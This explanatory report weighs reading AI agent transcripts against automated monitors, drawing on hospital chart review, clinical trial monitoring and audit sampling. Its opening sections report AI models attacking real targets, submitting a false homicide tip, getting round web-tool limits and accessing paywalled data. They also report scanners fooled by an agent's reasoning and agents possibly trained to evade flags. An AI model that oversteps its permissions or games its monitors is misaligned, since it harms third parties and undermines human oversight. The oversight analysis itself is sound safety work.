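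In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. Anthropic used the same method to rerun that part, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original transcript was less reassuring than it looked. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

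Automated reviewers can also accept an agent's reasoning too readily. Anthropic tested a scanner, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts after the event. On the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1 percent of the agent's actions because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and tool outputs, the scanner flagged about 50 percent.

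Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake, though. The scanner flagged the research model's run only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. It did not flag the tool calls and outputs alone. A team could scan each transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person read those where the results differ. This doubles the amount of scanning but protects against both errors.

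Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described automated monitors for transcripts of internal tests and a live classifier that blocks an action and alerts a person. Blocking can prevent harm, while a later scan only helps people discover it sooner. But blocking is unreliable when an attack looks like the permitted task. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's.

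### A false tip about a murder

Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins. When it found no more, it broadened the search to include milder cases in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways, as well as tests that give Claude internet access on purpose. The broader search found the next cases.

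Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases, from July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect, and submitted the form without a name.

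According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between its submission and October 7, so faster reporting after the discovery would have shortened the delay only slightly.

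A search for break-ins probably would not have flagged this run, because anyone may use the form. A rubric based on the agent's instructions might also have missed it, because the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The run probably counted as a success at the task, since the agent had invented an example task and completed it. Someone reading the transcript would have seen the problem at once, but nobody had a reason to open it.

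In other cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, accessed paywalled data, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Rijo points out that the company does not report how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how often such actions occur.

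Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. Bot Mutiny reports that the new tools blocked every case described in the report when the company tested them. This test was necessary, but the tools may do worse on new cases. Anthropic is still searching a larger set of transcripts, including those of its staff using Claude.

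### When reviewers may not read everything

A company can often search its own test transcripts freely, but customers' conversations may contain medical details, trade secrets or the names of people who never gave consent. The coding study avoided much of this problem by using public sessions and its own, but as a result, one person's habits could supply almost half of the cases.

Anthropic has developed two ways to learn from private conversations without people reading most of them. Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation. It then groups similar summaries and writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. It hides groups that are too small, because a description of a few people's conversations could identify those people. Analysts can see what many users are doing without seeing the conversations themselves.

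In early 2025, Anthropic described a related method for monitoring agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start with an overview and then read the sessions that look worrying. The combined summaries can reveal harm that no single session shows, such as thousands of harmless-looking clicks that together inflate an advertisement's numbers. Anthropic went further in 2026, using Claude to review millions of the company's own transcripts for one kind of misconduct, break-ins.

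Summarizing and grouping transcripts preserves common topics but loses rare events and small steps. If the shop hides groups of fewer than 50 conversations, analysts won't see a separate group for a fault that occurs in 30 of 10,000. Summaries can also omit common faults. A fair summary of the refund run is that a customer returned a leaking kettle and got $39.90 back, which doesn't mention the missing confirmation. If someone thinks of a specific question to ask, such as whether the customer agreed before the agent registered the return, the shop can reduce this loss by having the model answer it for each transcript and showing analysts only the totals.

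Redaction removes or replaces private details but keeps the sequence of events, so a person can still read the run closely. How much it hides depends on the method. Suppose a shop's agent copies one digit of an order number wrongly and looks up a stranger's order. If the software replaces every order number with "order number", the reader can't see the mistake. The reader can still see that the numbers differ if the software replaces the first with "order A" and the other with "order B".

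A reviewer can notice that one customer received four goodwill credits in a year only if that customer has the same label in all four conversations. But consistent labels also make it easier to work out who the customer is, because details from several conversations can together identify someone even if none does so alone. The shop could use new labels for each conversation in ordinary review and keep consistent ones for a few authorised people who investigate repeated credits. With either kind of label, a customer may still mention an illness or an employer in words that the software doesn't recognise as private, and removing every such passage could also remove the reason for the agent's decision.

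Confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from checking a developer's account. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. For the four break-ins, it agreed to give METR access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

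## What audits in medicine, clinical trials and accounting found

People have been reviewing AI agents for only a few years, but hospitals, clinical trial organizers and company auditors have had to choose between summary data and individual records for decades. Some researchers have compared the two in controlled studies. Reading hospital records revealed about ten times as many harms as the usual statistics did. In one large clinical trial, reading the records cost $2 million and turned up little that could have affected the result.

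### Hospital charts and the trigger method

Reading a patient's whole chart for signs of harm takes so long that few hospitals can do it routinely. The Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003, shortens the work. Nurses or pharmacists look through the charts of discharged patients for triggers, cues that something may have gone wrong, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove harm, since a doctor may have given the antidote as a precaution. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the surrounding notes to establish whether the patient's care caused an injury and how bad it was. A physician then checks their conclusion.

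Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared this method with two cheaper ones on the same 795 hospital stays. One was voluntary reporting, in which staff report incidents themselves. The other was a set of government-designed Patient Safety Indicators, which software computes from the codes a hospital assigns to each stay at discharge. They drew the stays at random from October 2004 at three large US hospitals with strong safety programmes.

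The three methods together found 393 harms. At one hospital, a separate team led by physicians also reviewed every available record of the same patients. The researchers used this review as the standard for measuring each method's sensitivity (recall) and specificity. They also tested a second automated system there, the Utah/Missouri classification, which uses many more discharge codes.

| Method | Harms found at three hospitals | Harmed patients detected at one hospital | Unharmed patients correctly cleared |
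|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Utah/Missouri classification | – | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 100% |

A hospital that relied on the indicators would have counted about 4 harms per 100 stays instead of 49. The gap is partly due to a broad definition of harm, which included injuries that nobody could have prevented. Of the 393 harms, 227 were in the mildest category, temporary harm that required some intervention. Earlier chart reviews with stricter definitions had found harm in 2.7 to 3.9 percent of stays, compared with 33.2 percent in this study. The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

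The statistics still found some cases that the readers missed. At every level of severity, the three methods' counts add up to the total, so apparently no two methods found the same harm, unless the researchers credited each harm to only one method. Of the eight fatal harms, the trigger tool accounts for four and the indicators for the other four. A hospital that dropped the indicators because of their 5.8 percent sensitivity might have missed half of them.

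Later research supports the finding about voluntary reports. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports revealed about 4 percent as many harms as the trigger method did. It also cites an average kappa of 0.65 between reviewers using the trigger tool, higher than most figures for people judging agent transcripts.

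Some hospitals use the method to follow harm over time. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 randomly chosen charts every month for four years. If a third of patients suffer some harm, the rate in a sample of 20 is typically off by about 10 percentage points, so one bad month is weak evidence that harm has increased. A year's 240 charts reduce the typical error to about 3 points.

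Software can do much of the first stage, because many triggers are entries in an electronic record. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, had automated the tool by 2010. Much like a scanner for agent transcripts, the automated tool flags cases for a person to read.

### Checking a clinical trial's records on site

A clinical trial usually collects data from patients at many hospitals, or sites, where staff copy information from medical records onto the trial's forms. In source data verification, a monitor visits a site and compares the forms with the original records, sometimes checking every entry. Klatte, in a doctoral thesis on trial monitoring, cites an estimate that this can cost up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

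In central statistical monitoring, statisticians compare data from all the sites without visiting them, looking for unusual patterns such as many missing values, implausible measurements or suspiciously few serious medical events.

*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment within the START trial, which tested when people with HIV should begin treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 99 sites to yearly monitoring visits and 97 to none. All the sites had central monitoring, and their own staff checked records twice a year, so the experiment measured what outside readers add to those checks. It did not compare reading with statistics alone.

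At the visited sites, 6.4 percent of participants had at least one of the violations the study counted, compared with 3.8 percent at the other sites. Most violations concerned consent, typically a missing signature page, and follow-up found nobody who had joined without proper consent. The largest relative difference was in eligibility, with twelve participants found ineligible at the visited sites and one at the others. Monitors found no altered or invented data in either group.

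The 469 visits took 16,599 hours and cost $2,035,392, 39 percent of it for travel. If the visited sites would otherwise have had the same rate of violations as the other sites, the visits revealed about 55 additional participants with a violation, at roughly $37,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues conclude that the visits had limited value for START.

That conclusion applies less well to fraud. By the rule of three, finding no fraud at 99 visited sites is compatible with fraud at up to 3 percent of sites. The experiment also couldn't show whether visits or central statistics are better at catching fraud, because neither found any.

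A trial could save money by visiting only the sites with suspicious data. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested this approach in three British-run cancer trials in the TEMPER study (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, 2018). They scored sites on triggers such as late forms, slow answers to queries, departures from the protocol, and general concern among trial staff. They then paired 42 visits to high-scoring sites with 42 visits to low-scoring sites that had similar numbers of patients and similar time in the trial. Site staff did not know why the monitors were coming.

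Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem on 88 percent of the triggered visits and 81 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because about four out of five low-scoring sites had problems, the rate at triggered sites had little room to be higher. More than 70 percent of the findings concerned consent, and most of these were about re-consent, in which patients sign again after receiving new information, such as an update on side effects. Without the re-consent findings, the figures were 86 and 60 percent. An independent committee had recommended this second comparison before the first analysis, so the researchers did not choose it in response to the first result.

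None of the problems threatened the results of the three trials. Most triggers predicted problems poorly. Slow answers, protocol departures and general concern had modest predictive value, while two other common triggers, late forms and high recruitment, had none that was clear.

A smaller study within one international trial had more success with central statistics. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Klatte, 2015) reports that monitors found major or critical problems at 11 of 12 sites that the statistics had flagged and at two of nine comparison sites. Combined with TEMPER, the study suggests that triggered visits find problems 1.83 times as often as ordinary visits, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55. Even so, 36 of 37 British academic trial units surveyed in 2018 used central monitoring to guide, target or supplement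 visits, according to *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020).

Even extensive checking can leave many problems uncorrected. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* reports on ADAMON, a study that compared full on-site checking with lighter checking based on each trial's risks. Auditors who did not know which kind a site had received then looked for major problems that the monitoring had failed to correct. They found at least one for 64.2 percent of participants under full checking and 59.2 percent under lighter checking, although full checking took 2.7 times as long on site. Monitoring reports suggest that one reason was that people in some trials responded so weakly to the monitors' findings that systematic problems persisted, which more checking would not have solved.

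Checking fewer entries doesn't always save money. In another study in Klatte's thesis, monitors checked either every entry or only the most important ones for 126 participants. The shorter check took 140 hours instead of 317, but it left 587 more queries for data managers and site staff. Resolving them took about 294 hours, which made the shorter check about €3,000 more expensive overall. A team working on AI agents could likewise lose the time it saves by not reading transcripts if developers then have to investigate unexplained failures.

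*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (Klatte et al., Cochrane, 2021), a systematic review, found only eight studies that had compared monitoring strategies prospectively. It rates the evidence that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive on-site checking at preventing major problems as moderate certainty, and the evidence for most of its other comparisons as low or very low certainty. It also reports that monitoring without site visits in the START trial missed some problems, but none that seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results. ADAMON's researchers caution that their study did not show that site visits can safely be dropped, because both of its groups received some.

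### Audit samples and tests of every transaction

A company's auditor has to judge whether its accounts contain errors large enough to mislead investors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, and its standard *AS 2315* covers sampling. The auditor first decides how much error in an account would be tolerable. The auditor usually has to examine individually any item that could contain more error than this on its own, such as one very large invoice. The auditor can sample the rest, as long as every item could be selected.

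The auditor then projects the errors in the sample onto the items it represents. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds a total overstatement of $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000. The auditor adds any errors from the individually examined items, compares the total with the tolerable amount, and allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually little error. The cause of an error matters as well as its size, because fraud ordinarily requires the auditor to consider wider implications than an honest mistake does.

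AS 2315 also warns against sampling from the wrong list. An auditor looking for sales that a company failed to record won't find them among the recorded sales, and has to start from something that includes them, such as shipping documents. Likewise, an online shop looking for refunds that its agent promised but never registered should start from the conversations, because those refunds won't be in the refund database.

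Auditors can now use software to test every transaction in an account. This removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but AS 2315 points out that an auditor can still miss an error by using the wrong test or failing to recognise the error. Someone also has to investigate the items the software flags. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) notes that the older rules explained how to evaluate a sample but not how to deal with these items. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, auditors must determine whether such items, individually or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls.

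If audit software flags 1 percent of a million transactions and each flagged one takes ten minutes to investigate, one auditor would need about 1,700 hours. Britain's Financial Reporting Council says in *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* that a large number of outliers is often a symptom of badly chosen settings. For instance, auditors who don't understand a business well may treat its ordinary month-end payments as suspicious. The Council suggests adjusting the settings after a first analysis and reserving the word "exception" for outliers that merit further investigation.

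Adjusting the settings is sensible if the auditor knows why the flagged items are harmless, but an auditor who only wants a shorter list could remove real errors along with the false alarms. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (Svanberg, 2025) proposes a machine-learning system whose adjustable threshold gives auditors full control over the number of exceptions. This solves the workload problem, but auditors would still have to sample items below the threshold to learn what they are missing.

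Filters are also limited to risks that auditors have thought of, according to *Outlier Detection in Auditing*. The paper proposes an algorithm that searches for unusual entries without needing a description of what errors look like, much as Hodoscope searches agents' actions. But such an algorithm can flag an unusual payment that is legitimate and miss a fraud that looks normal because someone repeats it every month.

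The accounting sources are weaker evidence than the medical studies. A rule shows what a regulator considers prudent, and a proposed system may work worse in practice. Neither measures how many more errors auditors find when they read more documents.

### Why reading helped more in hospitals

Much of the difference comes from the limits of the summary data. Discharge codes describe a patient's diagnoses and treatment in broad categories, and most harms in Classen's study produced no code that the safety indicators included. The Utah/Missouri classification used more codes from the same kind of data and detected eight times as large a share of harmed patients. It also raised more false alarms, but if a third of patients are harmed, about two thirds of the patients flagged by each system would actually have been harmed. Better statistics could therefore have closed part of the gap without chart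 review.

TEMPER supports the same conclusion. Its central data contained little about re-consent, so the triggers could hardly predict re-consent problems, and they discriminated much better when the researchers excluded those problems. In START, by contrast, central staff already had the data to spot many of the problems that could have changed the result. For an agent, a pass rate based on the final database doesn't measure whether a confirmation was missing. A team that finds such a fault by reading transcripts can often add a statistic for it, and further reading for that fault is then less useful.

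Rarity explains less, because both hospital harms and problems at cancer-trial sites were common. It has a larger effect on how much work it takes to find each case. Classen and colleagues' reviewers found roughly one harm for every two charts, while in START it took eight or nine visits to find each additional participant with a violation.

The seriousness of the findings matters more. An injury is a reason to change a hospital's practice even if its average results are good. A missing signature page may need correcting, but it doesn't show that a drug works better or worse than the trial reported. So a single invented patient would have justified more concern than dozens of START's consent findings.

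Many small errors matter less in a trial because the trial compares groups. Suppose 20 percent of patients on one treatment and 30 percent on another have a heart attack, and staff record 5 percent of the outcomes wrongly in each group, at random. The recorded rates will be about 23 and 32 percent, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9 but doesn't reverse. If staff make these errors only in the first group, the difference falls to 7 points, and if only in the second, it rises to 12. Checking every entry is therefore most useful when errors might favour one group. Stenning and colleagues found no sign of such a bias in their three trials.

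Errors in a company's accounts can also offset each other in a total, but a manager who wants to inflate profits will make them all in the same direction. In hospitals, good care for one patient doesn't offset the harm to another who received the wrong drug.

Whether grading errors cancel for an agent depends on what the team wants to know. A grader that makes random mistakes equally often for two agents will usually still rank them correctly if there are enough runs, but it is unreliable for judging whether one particular customer's refund was right. If a grader systematically rejects one agent's way of solving tasks, more runs will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

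### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

An agent's faults might become harder to find once developers start looking for them, whereas a wound infection doesn't become harder to find because a hospital looks for it. If developers train an agent to produce fewer flags, the training can reward runs in which the scanner misses a fault as well as runs without one. The same can happen without training if a team tries many sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest flags. The agent's own words can also influence the check, as when the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 led a scanner to treat a real break-in as a simulation.

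Accounting is the closest parallel to overseeing agents, because people who commit fraud may know how auditors work. An employee who knows that the auditor examines every payment above $10,000 can split a larger payment into smaller ones, but random selection still gives each of these a chance of being examined. Reading randomly chosen transcripts is therefore more useful for agents than the hospital and trial studies suggest, particularly when developers have used the scanner's results to improve the agent.

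Hospital charts can also be less complete than agent transcripts, because they contain only what staff wrote down. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that direct observation reveals more harms than chart review. An agent's scaffold can automatically record every tool call and its output, so a reader can establish that the agent never asked for confirmation. Someone reading a chart can't be sure of this, because a nurse may have asked a question without writing it down. The transcript may still lack the agent's reasoning or the later effects of its actions outside the system.

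Complete records are also cheaper to reach, because a reviewer can open a transcript without travelling. Travel made up 39 percent of START's bill. But the volume is far greater. START had 4,371 participants, and the shop's agent would produce that many conversations in about three days.

The most important difference may be that one model's fault can repeat across all its runs. Many doctors and nurses treat a hospital's patients, and they make different mistakes. A signature page lost at one START site would have been little evidence of problems at the other 195. An agent that misunderstands a returns policy may do so for every customer with a similar request, and many other companies may be using the same model. One careful reading can lead to a correction that applies to thousands of runs, so START's $37,000 per finding is a poor guide to the value of reading agents' transcripts.

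Repeated faults also tend to push results in the same direction, so they are less likely to cancel out. They can also appear suddenly, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight and change its behaviour for every customer. Hospital staff's mistakes usually change gradually. The Swedish hospital could therefore keep adding 20 charts a month to one series, but the shop would need a new random sample after each update.
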